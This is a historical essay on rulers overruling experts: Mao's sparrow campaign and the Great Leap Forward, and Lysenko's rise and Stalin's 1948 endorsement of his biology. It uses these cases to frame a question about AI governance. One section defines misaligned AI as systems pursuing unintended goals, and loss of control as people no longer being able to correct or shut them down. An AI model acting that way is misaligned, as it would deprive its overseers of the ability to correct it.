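# Autocrats overruling experts on technical questions: Lysenkoism, the Great Leap Forward and AI risk

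## What it means for a ruler to overrule experts

Joseph Stalin and his successor Nikita Khrushchev in the Soviet Union, and Mao Zedong in China, all overruled scientists and engineers on practical questions such as how to breed wheat, make steel and build dams. Their decisions halted Soviet genetics for years and contributed to the largest famine on record. In late 1955, for example, Mao put sparrows on a list of four pests to be wiped out, because sparrows ate grain. Biologists objected that sparrows also eat the insects that destroy crops. Zhu Xi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences pointed out that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to wipe out sparrows in 1744 and had to import them after insect outbreaks. Mao went ahead anyway (Frank, Wang and colleagues, *Campaigning for Extinction*, 2025).

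### Rulers, regimes and technical questions

An unchecked ruler is a leader whose decisions no court, legislature, party body, press or election can block or reverse. The phrase describes one person's position. Political scientists have a related term for a whole system of government: personalist rule, meaning an autocracy in which power rests with one person, as opposed to a party, army or committee that can restrain its leader. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, a study of economic growth under different kinds of dictatorship, give Mobutu Sese Seko's Zaire and Saddam Hussein's Iraq as personalist examples. Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party and Singapore under the People's Action Party are their examples of the other kind. (They draw the line a little wider than the definition above and include power that a small elite holds.)

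A dictator's freedom of action can also change while he is in office. Joseph Wright's *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* therefore measures party dominance, military rule and personalism separately, and lets each vary over time. Mao, for example, was increasingly embattled within his own party in 1956, according to a history of the period from the Association for Asian Studies. By the summer of 1959 he could force its leaders to choose between himself and his minister of defence, and they chose him. So for each decision, one has to ask who could have stopped it at the time, not only whether the country was a dictatorship.

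A technical question is about what will happen if people do a certain thing, such as whether killing sparrows will leave more grain. Experts have special authority only on these questions, which evidence can settle. An agronomist's opinion on what people ought to do, such as whether a state should feed its cities before its villages, counts no more than anyone else's. Decisions usually involve both kinds of question. A government setting how much grain a village must hand over needs to know how much the village grew and how much its people need to survive, and it also has to decide whose hunger matters more.

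Experts don't always have degrees. In the late 1950s, Chinese officials sent out pamphlets prescribing excessive seeding and deep ploughing, but the farmers who received them knew better and did not always comply. Farmers' knowledge could also be incomplete. They had told Mao that sparrows damaged the crops, which was true, but sparrows also ate insects that damaged the crops.

### Three errors

A ruler may back an unsound method, one that he adopts because of promises or doctrine and that has failed a fair test or never faced one. The best-known example is Stalin's support for Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who promised larger harvests from vernalization, which means chilling moistened seed so that farmers can sow winter crops in spring. In *Lysenkoism in Biology*, the historian Lewis Siegelbaum attributes Lysenko's appeal partly to Soviet leaders' desperation for more food. They also preferred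 his plain speech to the restraint of academic scientists. This kind of error requires somebody who brings the ruler a promise.

A ruler needs no promoter to dismiss a warning. He already has a plan, and he carries it out even though experts tell him it will do harm. Even a sensible ruler can do this. A commentary on VoxDev, a website about development economics, describes the apparent logic of the sparrow order as "not irrational on its face". Sparrows do eat grain, but the planners overlooked what would happen to the insects.

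Failing to correct a mistake comes later, when a ruler continues a policy after it has produced bad results. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, gave Mao a deferential private letter about waste and exaggeration in the Great Leap Forward, the campaign Mao had begun in 1958 to raise farm and industrial output very quickly through mass mobilization. Mao took the letter as a personal attack, and the campaign continued. Specialist knowledge matters less at this stage, since anyone who sees an empty granary has much of the relevant evidence. To correct the mistake, the ruler has to learn of the failure and be willing to admit it.

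A ruler can make one of these errors without the others. Mao dismissed the warning about sparrows, but he took them off the list of pests in March 1960, about two years after the mass killing began. Soviet leaders held on to Lysenko's biology for much longer. Genetic research stopped in 1948 and, according to Siegelbaum, resumed only in the mid-1960s.

A correction does not prove that the ruler has started listening to experts, either. The historian Geng Jin (耿金, 2023) argues in *近代以來“麻雀問題”的全球化與滅雀運動*, a history of campaigns against sparrows around the world, that China ended its campaign because of lost grain and that biologists' objections were not the deciding factor. The government wanted more grain throughout, and it called off the hunt once it saw that killing sparrows left it with less grain, though officials still had instructions to drive out or kill any bird that got into a granary.

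### Four situations that look similar

Many disasters under dictators involve none of these errors, or involve them only in part.

Subordinates may deceive the ruler. During the Great Leap Forward, local people replanted crops along Mao's route to make the fields look impossibly dense, and local leaders reported harvests that did not exist. The state raised its levy on the farms from 20 to 28 percent, while grain production fell by 30 percent between 1958 and 1960, according to the Association for Asian Studies history. A leader who raises a levy after reading of a record harvest has not overruled anyone. But Mao was partly responsible for his own ignorance. In 1957 the party had begun branding half a million people or more as "rightists", which ruined their careers and sent many to labour camps. Local leaders who remembered this felt that they had to meet absurd quotas or invent the figures.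 In such cases one has to ask both what the ruler knew and why he did not know more.

A ruler may also understand that people will die and judge the goal worth the deaths. That is a moral wrong rather than a technical mistake, so better advice would not have prevented it. Telling the two apart requires evidence of what the government expected, which is hard to find. Frank and colleagues found some for the sparrow campaign. They compared counties with habitat suited to sparrows to those without it, and found that the state had raised grain quotas in the suitable counties, where yields then fell most. They read this as a sign that the government expected larger harvests there. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the quotas would also have risen if officials in those counties had exaggerated their harvests more than others.

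Sometimes a ruler follows his experts and the experts are wrong. In the United States, for example, people began importing English sparrows in the 1850s to eat caterpillars, as Geng describes. Opinion then turned against the birds, and in 1889 the Department of Agriculture recommended exterminating them after examining the stomachs of birds from across North America. By the 1940s American ecologists were calling for a fresh assessment. If the advice of 1889 was mistaken, the mistake was the department's, and a government that followed it would have done what governments are supposed to do. The episode also weakens one of Zhu Xi's arguments, which cited American and Australian cities that imported sparrows to control pests, because people in both countries later turned against the bird.

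A ruler who takes a side among divided experts is harder to judge. Zheng Zuoxin, one of China's best-known ornithologists, wrote in the *People's Daily* in January 1956 that over a whole year sparrows did far more harm than good. In November 1959 the Academy of Sciences reported to Mao that scientists at home and abroad still did not entirely agree, so Mao was not defying a united profession. But he went further than Zheng, the expert on his side, who accepted that sparrows in cities and forests could be left alive. Crowds hunted them in Beijing and Shanghai anyway. Geng suspects that the public clamour had influenced Zheng.

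More generally, a ruler's known preferences can create the division among experts that he then appears to settle. Siegelbaum lists five academic disputes that the Soviet party decided between 1947 and 1951. One was in biology. In the other four (philosophy, linguistics, physiology and political economy), the outcome was less clear-cut, and the experts could not know beforehand which faction would win the party's approval. Scientists in that position have good reason to guess what the leadership wants. A split among them is good evidence of real uncertainty only if both sides can publish and run trials without fear.

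### A test for a true case

To establish that a ruler overruled experts, and that it mattered, one has to answer four questions:

1. What did people know at the time?
2. Who said so?
3. Did the ruler hear it?
4. What would have happened had he heeded it?

In 1956, biologists had some evidence against killing sparrows, but it could not have shown how large the damage would be. They knew that sparrows catch insects while raising their young, which Zheng conceded even as he called for the killing, and they had precedents from other countries. Zheng's own preliminary analysis of what Chinese sparrows ate appeared only in 1957. Frank and colleagues report that insects make up as much as 70 to 80 percent of a fledgling sparrow's diet, but they take that figure from a 2007 study. The earlier evidence was enough to support Zhu's request for more research before anyone judged the overall harms and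 benefits.

Zhu was a renowned biologist at the country's leading scientific institution, and other scientists objected with him. It is less certain whether Mao heard them in time. Frank and colleagues write that Zhu warned Mao, but they rely on a news website for this part of the story. The evidence is firmer for late 1959, when the Academy submitted its report and Mao, two days later, ordered copies for party officials at a conference.

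Historians can seldom offer more than a judgment on the last question, because it requires a comparison with events that never took place. Here the comparison between counties provides an estimate. Killing the sparrows accounts for 19.6 percent of the fall in national crop yields during the famine and for nearly two million deaths, out of a total that scholars put at between 16.5 and 45 million. If that is roughly right, following Zhu's advice would have saved many people but would not have prevented the famine.

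### Heredity and collective farming

Lysenkoism is Lysenko's doctrine that the environment can reshape heredity, together with the political campaign that imposed it. The doctrine rests on the inheritance of acquired characteristics, the idea that changes an organism undergoes during its life pass to its descendants. On this view, a blacksmith's children are born with stronger arms, and wheat that has lived through a cold spring bears hardier seed. Genes are stretches of DNA that parents pass to their offspring, and they influence traits such as height or resistance to frost. Geneticists hold that cold affects the plant but, as a rule, doesn't change the genes in its seed. A breeder who accepts this has to cross plants and select the best of them over many generations, whereas one who believes that acquired changes are inherited can hope to remake a crop in a few seasons.

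When Stalin had to choose a side in the Soviet dispute of the 1930s and 1940s, geneticists knew where genes were but did not yet agree on what they were made of. The historian Xiong Weimin (熊卫民) notes in *分子生物学在中国的独特发展道路(1958—1976)*, a history of molecular biology in China, that Thomas Hunt Morgan had placed genes on chromosomes, the threadlike structures inside cells, by 1910. James Watson and Francis Crick proposed the double-helix structure of DNA only in 1953.

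The dispute mattered to ordinary farmers because the Soviet state had gained the power to tell them how to farm. Under the Five Year Plans, which began in 1928, the state forced peasant families to give up their holdings and join large collective farms, a policy called collectivization. The farms then had to deliver fixed quotas of grain to the state (procurement). Between six and eight million people starved as a result of forced collectivization, according to the Association for Asian Studies history.

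China followed the Soviet model, gradually at first. Teams of about ten families shared labour, tools and draught animals but kept their property. Cooperatives of about fifty households then pooled their land as well, but each family still owned its plot and was paid for both its land and its work. Late in 1955 Mao introduced cooperatives of about 250 households, which took ownership of the land, animals and tools and paid members only for their labour. The communes of 1958 had around 5,500 households each. They ran farming, industry, schools, health care and local government, and fed everyone in communal kitchens.

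The size of these units made technical mistakes more dangerous. Geng points out that when families farmed for themselves, children kept sparrows off the crop, which posed no threat to the sparrow population. Collective farming removed that limit. Much the same applies to seed and ploughing. A family that tries a bad method spoils its own field, and the neighbours can see the difference. An order covering a whole commune spoils the fields of thousands of households, and may leave nobody nearby still farming the old way to show what went wrong.

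### The question about AI

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. Mao could still call off the sparrow hunt in 1960, after two years of damage. A ruler who let a loss of control happen could not, by definition, reverse his mistake in this way, so the outcome would depend mostly on the decisions he made beforehand. Suppose an unchecked ruler governs a country that builds powerful AI, and the scientists who understand it best think he is making a mistake. Is he more likely to dismiss their warnings, or to accept that the danger is real but back an unsound safety method that he favours?

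## How Lysenko won official backing, 1929–1941

### What vernalization does

Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn, and it needs weeks of cold before it will form ears. Spring wheat doesn't need this cold, so farmers can sow it after the snow melts and harvest it the same summer. Winter wheat usually yields more, but a severe winter can kill it in the ground. If a farmer then sows the same variety again in spring, the new plants go without the cold they need and produce leaves but hardly any grain. Vernalization supplies the cold before sowing. The farmer moistens the seed until it is about to sprout, keeps it near freezing for several weeks and sows it in spring. According to the popular science site OpenMind, this made a harvest possible even after an icy winter had destroyed the autumn sowing.

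Chilling does have a real effect on the plant. Nikolai Vavilov, the Soviet Union's leading plant scientist, had gathered seeds from all over the world and wanted to cross them with Soviet varieties. In *Советское научное растениеводство* ("Soviet scientific plant growing", 1935), he reported on winter barleys from countries such as Algeria, Morocco and Egypt that researchers had grown near Leningrad. When sown in autumn, they usually died over the winter, and when sown in spring, they never formed ears. After chilling, all of them ripened, and some yielded more than the best Soviet spring varieties.

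This effect was known before Lysenko. John Klippart in the United States and Efim Grachev in Russia had studied it in the 19th century, and Gustav Gassner studied it in Germany early in the 20th, according to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019). None of this work had shown an increase in yields. In the late 1920s, Lysenko was a junior agronomist at an experimental station in Azerbaijan, where he began studying how low temperatures affected cotton and cereals. His supervisor there, Nikolai Derevitskii, specialized in agricultural statistics, a subject Lysenko later rejected.

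Lysenko added two claims to what others already knew about vernalization. He promised that it would greatly increase yields on ordinary farms, and he believed that it changed the plant's heredity and could permanently turn winter wheat into spring wheat. Geneticists already knew that the second claim was false. The first was an open question in 1929. A crop that ripens sooner may escape an early frost or a late drought, so there was some reason to expect higher yields, but only field trials could show whether the increase was large enough to justify the work.

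### The advice of November 1929

Lysenko's work reached the newspapers when Soviet farming was in trouble. Franciscon and Franciscon (2025), in *Uma breve história da biologia soviética sob o lysenkoísmo*, describe a press anxious for good news in 1929, when 90 percent of Ukraine's winter wheat had been lost. Stalin was also forcing the peasants into collective farms, and the government wanted quick results from its scientists. Aleksandr Shlikhter, Ukraine's commissar (minister) for agriculture, began to promote vernalization as a kind of miracle. In a chapter of deJong-Lambert and Krementsov (2017), *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*, Lukas Joos finds that the newspapers repeated the views of Shlikhter's ministry, whose officials had their own motives for favouring Lysenko. Joos disagrees with earlier historians, who gave the press much of the credit for Lysenko's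 fame.

On 11 November 1929 four specialists gave their opinions on vernalization in the *Agricultural Paper*, a Soviet newspaper. The breeders Petr Lisitsyn and Nikolai Tulaikov, the geneticist Andrei Sapegin and the plant physiologist Nikolai Maksimov called the technique promising but advised comprehensive testing before farms adopted it widely. Borinskaya and colleagues suggest that the four were partly responding to pressure from the authorities, which may explain their praise.

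The authorities ignored the advice, and in 1931 they ordered farms to start using vernalization immediately. By 1934 farms were using it on about a million hectares, according to Vavilov's figures.

The state could easily have run a proper test. Experimenters could have chilled half of a batch of seed, sown the two halves in neighbouring strips assigned by lot, and weighed the grain at harvest. They would have needed to repeat this at several dozen places for three years, since one warm spring can make any method look good, and to subtract the cost of the extra labour. The Soviet Union had about 1,300 experimental stations for improving crops in 1932, according to Franciscon and Franciscon. By 1935 it also had a network of 192 plots that compared some 2,000 varieties by a fixed procedure. If the stations had started in the spring of 1930, they would have had three harvests to report by the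 autumn of 1932. Waiting would have done little harm, because farms could have gone on sowing as they always had.

It is unclear whether Stalin knew of the advice. The decision seems to have been made by agricultural officials, who answered to him and knew that he wanted fast results. The men who asked for caution were also in a weak position. In 1928 the government had tried a group of engineers for sabotage, beginning a wider campaign against "old bourgeois specialists", experts who had trained before the Revolution. Lysenko, a peasant's son who had qualified in 1925, was the kind of specialist the government wanted to promote. In the autumn of 1929, when the four published their advice, he got his own laboratory in Odessa to study vernalization.

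### Two or three years against four or five

The geneticists promised the government new crop varieties within four to five years. Lysenko said he could produce them in two to three, and soon announced successes that Borinskaya and colleagues call imaginary. The geneticists had little to offer in response. Many of them worked on fruit flies, which breed quickly and are good for studying heredity but could not help feed a hungry country in the short term. Rispoli (2014) notes in *The Role of Isaak Prezent in the Rise and Fall of Lysenkoism* that because nobody yet knew what genes were made of, a person could deny that they existed and still have a career in agriculture.

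Choosing whoever promises most is a bad way to choose even when everyone is honest. Suppose ten teams each propose a way to raise the harvest, and all ten methods would raise it by 5 percent. The teams don't know this, and each makes an independent forecast whose error follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of an error) of 4 percentage points. A minister adopts the method with the highest forecast. On average, the highest of ten such forecasts is 1.54 standard deviations too high, or about 6 points, so the minister expects about 11 percent and gets 5. He will be disappointed nearly every time, because the winning forecast is too high unless all ten teams guess too low, which happens once in 1,024 cases.

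The problem gets worse with more proposals, or if some teams are less careful than others. The average overstatement is 0.56 standard deviations with two proposals and 2.5 with a hundred. If one of the ten teams makes forecasting errors four times as large as the others', but its method is just as good, it will make the highest forecast about 36 percent of the time, rather than 10 percent. When it wins, it will have promised 22 percent on average. So a minister who picks the highest forecast tends to pick careless people, even if nobody lies to him.

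Testing the winner again solves most of this problem. The second trial also has random error, but its result is as likely to be too low as too high, so on average it is right. The four specialists had recommended this in 1929. Without a second trial, people learn that large promises get funded and that nobody checks them afterwards. Lysenko made new promises of higher yields whenever he had a failure to cover up.

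Russia had earlier rejected a new way of growing cereals that resembled vernalization in some respects. Nikolai Demchinsky and his son Boris had offered it as a cure for the country's food shortages. Olga Elina, writing in the same volume as Joos, holds scientists partly responsible for the country's decision to adopt Lysenko's method after rejecting the Demchinskys'. Lysenko had scientific support that the Demchinskys lacked, and the most valuable support came from Vavilov.

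### Vavilov's support

Vavilov was president of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences, which the government had founded in 1929 to direct farm research across the country. In 1932 he spoke enthusiastically about Lysenko's work at an international genetics congress in Ithaca, New York. He was mainly interested in its use for breeding. A breeder can cross two plants only if they flower at the same time, and many of the foreign plants in Vavilov's collection would not flower in the Soviet north. Chilling the seed solved that problem and could also give breeders more than one generation in a season.

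The following year a government office that assisted scientists was looking for prize candidates. Isaak Prezent, a Marxist philosopher who later became Lysenko's closest collaborator, wrote to leading scientists on the office's behalf. In the letter, which Rispoli reproduces, he admitted that neither Lysenko nor any research body had put the work forward. He asked the scientists to rate it and said the office would consider a prize if the ratings were high. Vavilov, the country's top expert, gave officials the endorsement they had in effect asked for, nominating Lysenko and describing vernalization as the greatest achievement in plant physiology for decades.

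It is hard to say how freely Vavilov gave his support. After the crop failures of 1932 and 1933, Iakov Iakovlev, the Soviet commissar for agriculture, asked him to give Lysenko every assistance. Borinskaya and colleagues believe that Vavilov helped Lysenko in good faith, and his praise in Ithaca, which came before the request, suggests that he was sincere. By 1935 he was also endorsing the claim about yields. In his article of that year he wrote that trials on collective and state farms between 1932 and 1934 had shown positive results for wheat, and that the method's great practical importance was beyond doubt. In the same passage he conceded that scientists still understood very little about how vernalization worked.

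In the early 1930s the government overruled its experts on Lysenko only in part. A minister could truthfully say that the president of the agricultural academy supported him. But the experts had also advised testing first, and the government ignored that advice while making full use of their praise. Nils Roll-Hansen, a historian of the affair quoted in Turney's *Why dogma into science won't go*, concludes that bad science "grew out of good" under the influence of Soviet science policy. The early history of vernalization fits that description well. Lysenko began with a real effect and a useful laboratory technique, and officials turned the technique into a national farming programme before anyone had established that it raised yields.

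### How Lysenko produced his evidence

The positive results that Vavilov mentioned came from questionnaires that Lysenko's staff sent to collective farms, in which the farms reported how much their treated fields had produced. Such reports are nearly worthless as evidence. A treated field might have had better soil than the untreated one beside it, or the farm might have sown it on a better day. A manager who was under orders to vernalize his seed had a strong reason to report that it had worked. A farm whose damp seed had rotted in the shed might not have returned the questionnaire.

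Experimenters deal with these problems by growing a control group of untreated plants under the same conditions and calculating how large a difference chance alone could produce. Lysenko refused to do either, according to *“Make America Healthy Again” will make the world sicker*, a 2025 paper on American health policy that uses him as a warning.

Lysenko preferred to cite how widely farms used his methods. His book on the theory of vernalization, published in Estonian as *Jarovisatsiooni teoreetilised alused* (1947), opens with a list of techniques that Soviet farms had adopted or were about to adopt. But farms had adopted vernalization because the government ordered them to, so the number of hectares sown with vernalized seed measured only how well they obeyed.

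Historians disagree about whether Lysenko believed his own results. The 2025 paper accuses him of using fraudulent data. Franciscon and Franciscon compared his articles and found that he contradicted his own principles when it suited him, which they take as a sign of deliberate deception. Muddled thinking can also produce contradictions, so this isn't proof. Whether he was dishonest or mistaken made little difference to the harvest, and a proper trial would have exposed either equally well.

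By 1935 vernalization had failed in practice. Vernalizing the seed for a whole farm meant wetting tonnes of grain and keeping it cold for weeks without letting it rot or sprout too far, and the treated seed often germinated badly. Borinskaya and colleagues describe the work as unrealistically laborious and sometimes harmful, and say that when Lysenko's techniques did go through standard scientific tests, the results often failed to confirm the gains he had claimed.

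### Did Lysenko cause the famine of 1932–1933?

Popular accounts often blame Lysenko for mass starvation in the Soviet Union. Huxley's *Revelations in Science*, an article in a popular magazine, includes a 1930s photograph of Lysenko measuring wheat in Ukraine, with a caption saying that political faith in his pseudoscience led to mass famine. The Linda Hall Library, a US science library, describes widespread crop failures from wheat that "refused to be vernalized".

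Vernalization came too late and covered too little land to have caused the famine of 1932 and 1933. The order to introduce it came in 1931, and farms needed time to carry it out. In 1934, when vernalization was more common than it had been during the famine, farms used it on only about a million hectares, while the country sowed roughly 100 million hectares of grain a year. Even if every vernalized field had produced nothing, contrary to all the evidence, the country would have lost the harvest from about 1 percent of its grain area. Particular districts could have suffered more, but a famine on this scale needs a much larger cause.

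Collectivization helped cause the famine. More peasants joined collective farms in 1931 than in any other year of the campaign, and they had little reason to work hard for a harvest that the state would take. The state collected more grain than it had been able to before 1930 and exported large amounts in 1930 and 1931, which left the farms with almost no reserves when the harvest failed. Drought made the shortage worse. None of this depended on Lysenko, whose only important post during the famine was at his laboratory in Odessa.

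The influence ran mostly in the other direction. Hunger made officials desperate for a quick remedy, and Iakovlev's request that Vavilov help Lysenko came after the famine. If the government had followed the advice of 1929, farms would have been spared a great deal of pointless work, but the famine would have happened anyway. (The case against Lysenko is stronger in China, where farms adopted his ideas about planting crops close together in the late 1950s.)

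### From argument to denunciation

When vernalization failed, Lysenko blamed sabotage by enemies. This explanation appealed to Stalin, who was looking for enemies everywhere by 1935. It also made the method almost impossible to refute, because each new failure counted as evidence of more sabotage, and a scientist who reported one risked becoming a suspect. Lysenko therefore rose as his results got worse. In 1935, the year vernalization proved impractical, the government made him a member of the agricultural academy and removed Vavilov as its president.

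Prezent, who had joined Lysenko by 1934, supplied the political language and helped him turn a theory about the effect of temperature on plants into a general doctrine of heredity. They named it after Ivan Michurin, a popular fruit breeder who died in 1935. Rispoli notes that Lysenko had not openly opposed genetics when he met Prezent. Now he and his followers called it bourgeois, racist and fascist. It helped them that some Western geneticists had supported eugenics, the attempt to improve the human race through selective breeding, which the Soviet government had banned in 1930.

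The geneticists still thought they could win by argument. In December 1936 the academy held a week-long debate at their request, and they criticized Lysenko's experiments in detail. They also won more money for genetics research. But the charges had damaged them with the party. The Politburo, its highest body, postponed an international genetics congress that was to meet in Moscow in 1937, and the organizers moved it to Edinburgh. A debate of this kind suited Lysenko better than his opponents because party officials decided who had won, and they understood an accusation of fascism but could not judge an experiment on wheat.

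By then Stalin's Great Purge had begun, and losing an argument could be fatal. In April 1937 Lysenko complained at a meeting of the academy's leaders that they were not supporting his work enough. Soon afterwards the state shot the academy's president, Aleksandr Muralov, and his deputies, A. S. Bondarenko and Georgii Meister. Between 1936 and 1938 it shot 12 of the academy's 52 members on false charges. Lysenko cannot have been responsible for all of these deaths, since the Purge killed people in every profession. But he denounced colleagues in public at a time when denunciation often led to arrest, and he gained from the vacancies, becoming president of the academy in 1938.

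Vavilov was by now openly criticizing Lysenko. In June 1939 Lysenko and Prezent complained about him to Vyacheslav Molotov, the prime minister, and accused him of trying to make it look as if the Soviet Union persecuted science. Geneticists also appealed to the party leadership, and that October a group of party philosophers presided over a second debate. The debate settled nothing, and the party still did not give Lysenko everything he wanted. According to deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, the officials agreed with him that genetics was of no practical use, but they rebuked him for using his posts against his opponents.

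The secret police arrested Vavilov in August 1940. Borinskaya and colleagues attribute the arrest to the letter to Molotov, although the letter was more than a year old by then and other things may also have counted against him. A court sentenced him to death in July 1941, according to Memorial University's *History of Soviet Genetics*. He died of starvation in prison in January 1943. The government cleared his name in 1955.

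Lysenko took over Vavilov's Institute of Genetics. Vavilov's other institute, which held the seed collection, went to Iohann Eichfeld, a former student who had sided with Lysenko. At least ten of its leading researchers were shot or died in prison, and twelve more spent years in prison or exile. Eichfeld dismissed almost all of Vavilov's remaining followers. By the end of 1940 Lysenko and his allies controlled nearly every important centre for genetics and plant breeding in the Soviet academies. Some university departments held out, and biologists could still teach genetics and criticize Lysenko in print until Stalin banned the subject in 1948. Germany invaded in June 1941, and the dispute stopped for the rest of the war.

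## Stalin's ban on genetics and its slow reversal, 1945–1965

### Criticism of Lysenko after the war

After the war Lysenko still headed the agricultural academy and the Institute of Genetics, but Soviet biologists began to attack his work again. Many wrote to the party's Central Committee to complain that he tolerated no criticism and used his posts against opponents. Borinskaya and colleagues report that in December 1945 leaders of the USSR Academy of Sciences protested against his election to its Presidium because of his poor scientific reputation. The following year the Academy elected the geneticist Nikolai Dubinin a corresponding (junior) member despite Lysenko's opposition, and planned to open an institute for Dubinin.

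According to Kojevnikov's *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work* (1998), the wheat geneticist Anton Zhebrak, who worked for a time in the Central Committee's propaganda department, told the party that Lysenko was damaging the reputation of Soviet science among the Western allies. This argument was good only while the Soviet Union was on friendly terms with those allies. In the autumn of 1947, with the Cold War under way, Zhebrak had to answer charges of unpatriotic behaviour before a "court of honour", and his political career ended, according to the Russian version of Kojevnikov's article.

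Lysenko had meanwhile given biologists another reason to object by denying that members of the same species compete with one another. Darwin's theory depends on such competition, and farmers thin seedlings to reduce it, so that the remaining plants get enough light and water. Scientists criticized Lysenko's view in the press and at two conferences at Moscow University. One of his supporters, the philosopher Beletsky (1948), complained that the second conference had lasted a week and that all of its roughly 40 papers were directed against Lysenko.

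On 10 April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, a young chemist who headed the Central Committee's science section, lectured party propagandists on the dispute. His father, Andrei Zhdanov, was the party's chief ideologist, and Yuri later married Stalin's daughter. Yuri said the dispute was between two schools of Soviet biology, both with real achievements, and that it was wrong to treat it as a fight between Soviet and bourgeois science. He also said that Lysenko had suppressed other approaches and done direct harm. He described this as only his personal opinion, but Lysenko could see that party officials around the country would take it as an instruction. A week later Lysenko complained to Stalin. When he got no answer, he offered the minister of agriculture his resignation as president of the academy.

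### Stalin's branching wheat

Stalin already had a personal interest in Lysenko's work. In December 1946 he had summoned Lysenko to the Kremlin and given him seed of branching wheat, a southern variety whose ear divides into several spikes and so carries far more grain than an ordinary one. The country was in another famine, which killed about two million people, and Stalin hoped the wheat would greatly increase the harvest.

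Branching wheat has bigger ears, but it needs rich soil and a lot of room, and a field's yield depends on the number of ears as well as the grain in each one. If each ear holds four times as much grain but the field has only a fifth as many ears, the harvest is 20 percent smaller. The biologist Zhores Medvedev (2003) writes in *Stalin och Lysenko* that branching wheat also resisted disease poorly and that its flour had too little gluten to make bread. Lysenko knew that earlier attempts to grow it on farms had failed, but he promised to solve the problem in two or three years by "retraining" the plant.

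Soviet farms at the time usually harvested 700 to 800 kilograms of wheat per hectare, and 2,000 in exceptionally good conditions. Lysenko promised Stalin 15,000, according to Borinskaya and colleagues, which is about twenty times the usual yield. (Medvedev gives the promise as 10,000 kilograms in 1948, with 100,000 hectares under the new wheat by 1951.)

Lysenko praised the wheat in newspapers before he had harvested any, and mentioned that Stalin was personally involved. The 1947 harvest was poor. In Odessa the wheat yielded 500 kilograms per hectare, half the regional average, and in Omsk frost destroyed the whole crop. Yields at his own station near Moscow ranged from 400 to 3,000 kilograms per hectare. On 27 October he sent Stalin a detailed report on the harvest and asked for support against the geneticists, whose theory he linked to racism and eugenics.

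Stalin replied on 31 October. He thought Lysenko had chosen the wrong places, because Odessa was too dry and Moscow had too little sun, and he suggested trying near Kiev or in western Ukraine. He promised the government's support for the project. He then turned to biological theory and wrote that Michurin's position was the only scientific one. The "Weismannists", who denied that acquired characteristics could be inherited, did not deserve discussion. (August Weismann was a 19th-century German biologist who argued that changes in the body do not reach the cells that produce offspring.)

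So Stalin knew about the bad harvest when he promised his support. His explanation was reasonable, and a trial near Kiev could have tested it, but he sent Lysenko's report to the whole Politburo for discussion before anyone had run one. Lysenko sowed a larger area in 1948, and that crop failed too, but this time the newspapers did not report it.

### Stalin edits a scientific report

According to the memoirs of Dmitri Shepilov, Stalin said at a Politburo meeting in late May 1948 that the party must support Lysenko and crush "our own Morganists", meaning Soviet followers of Thomas Hunt Morgan. Shepilov was a propaganda official who had approved Yuri Zhdanov's lecture, and he had reason to present himself as a victim. A diary that a government minister kept at the time is better evidence. According to the diary, Stalin said on 31 May that there was no room in the party for personal opinions.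 He admitted that Lysenko had made mistakes as a scientist and as a man, and said that someone had to control him. But he said that trying to destroy Lysenko as a scientist would help people like Zhebrak.

Andrei Zhdanov began to prepare a party resolution in Lysenko's favour. Stalin decided that Lysenko himself should present a report at a meeting of the agricultural academy, so that the verdict would seem to come from scientists. To make the outcome more certain, the Politburo appointed followers of Lysenko to the academy.

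Stalin then edited Lysenko's text. Vladimir Esakov and Kirill Rossianov found the marked draft in the party archives in the early 1990s, and Rossianov published a study of it in the history of science journal *Isis* in 1993. Medvedev summarizes the changes:

- Stalin removed the word "Soviet" from the title, "On the Situation in Soviet Biological Science".
- He struck out an entire section on the false foundations of bourgeois biology. Where Lysenko had claimed that all science has a class basis, Stalin wrote in the margin: "Ha, ha, ha … and mathematics? And Darwin?"
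- He replaced "bourgeois" throughout, so that "bourgeois genetics", for example, became "reactionary genetics".
- He asked why a passage attacking other geneticists had left out Weismann, and Lysenko added twelve paragraphs on him.
- He added a statement that in the debates of the early 20th century the followers of Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed in the inheritance of acquired characteristics, had been closer to the truth than the Weismannists.

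Stalin removed much of the Marxist and anti-Western language from the report and strengthened its biological claim. He laughed at the idea that science depends on class, but he believed that plants pass on acquired changes to their offspring. He may also have wanted the report to sound scientific so that it would carry more weight.

### The session of August 1948

On the evening of 27 July, Stalin spent an hour in the Kremlin going through the changes with Lysenko. He told Lysenko to announce that the Central Committee had read and approved the report, which Medvedev says was untrue.

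About 700 people attended the session, which opened in Moscow on 31 July. The organizers had prepared it so quickly that many of Lysenko's opponents did not know about it. The geneticist Iosif Rapoport learned of it by chance and had trouble getting into the building. Lysenko spoke for the whole first day, and on the second day the participants visited his experimental station to see the branching wheat.

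Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. The physiologist Boris Zavadovskii pointed out that farms were already growing wheat and rye developed by geneticists on millions of hectares. Rapoport said that biologists were close to understanding what genes were, and that this would have enormous practical benefits. Petr Zhukovskii, a botanist, asked for a free debate at another time and place, with notice for both sides. Lysenko's supporters replied that the debate had ended in 1939.

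This reply followed party custom, as Kojevnikov explains. Communists could argue before a party congress, but once the congress had voted, the losing side had to "disarm". Anyone who kept arguing was considered a saboteur. In biology, this rule prevented scientists from correcting a mistake with new evidence, because producing such evidence broke party discipline.

Lysenko kept the party's support secret until the last day, 7 August, when he said he had received a note asking what the Central Committee thought of his paper. He answered that the Committee had approved it, and the audience stood and applauded, according to the official record, *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948). Three of the eight defenders of genetics recanted at once, and all the others except Rapoport did so later. According to *Time* magazine's article *Dear Teacher*, Zhebrak wrote to *Pravda*, the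 party newspaper, that as a party member he could not keep views "recognized as erroneous by the Central Committee", but he did not claim that anyone had refuted them.

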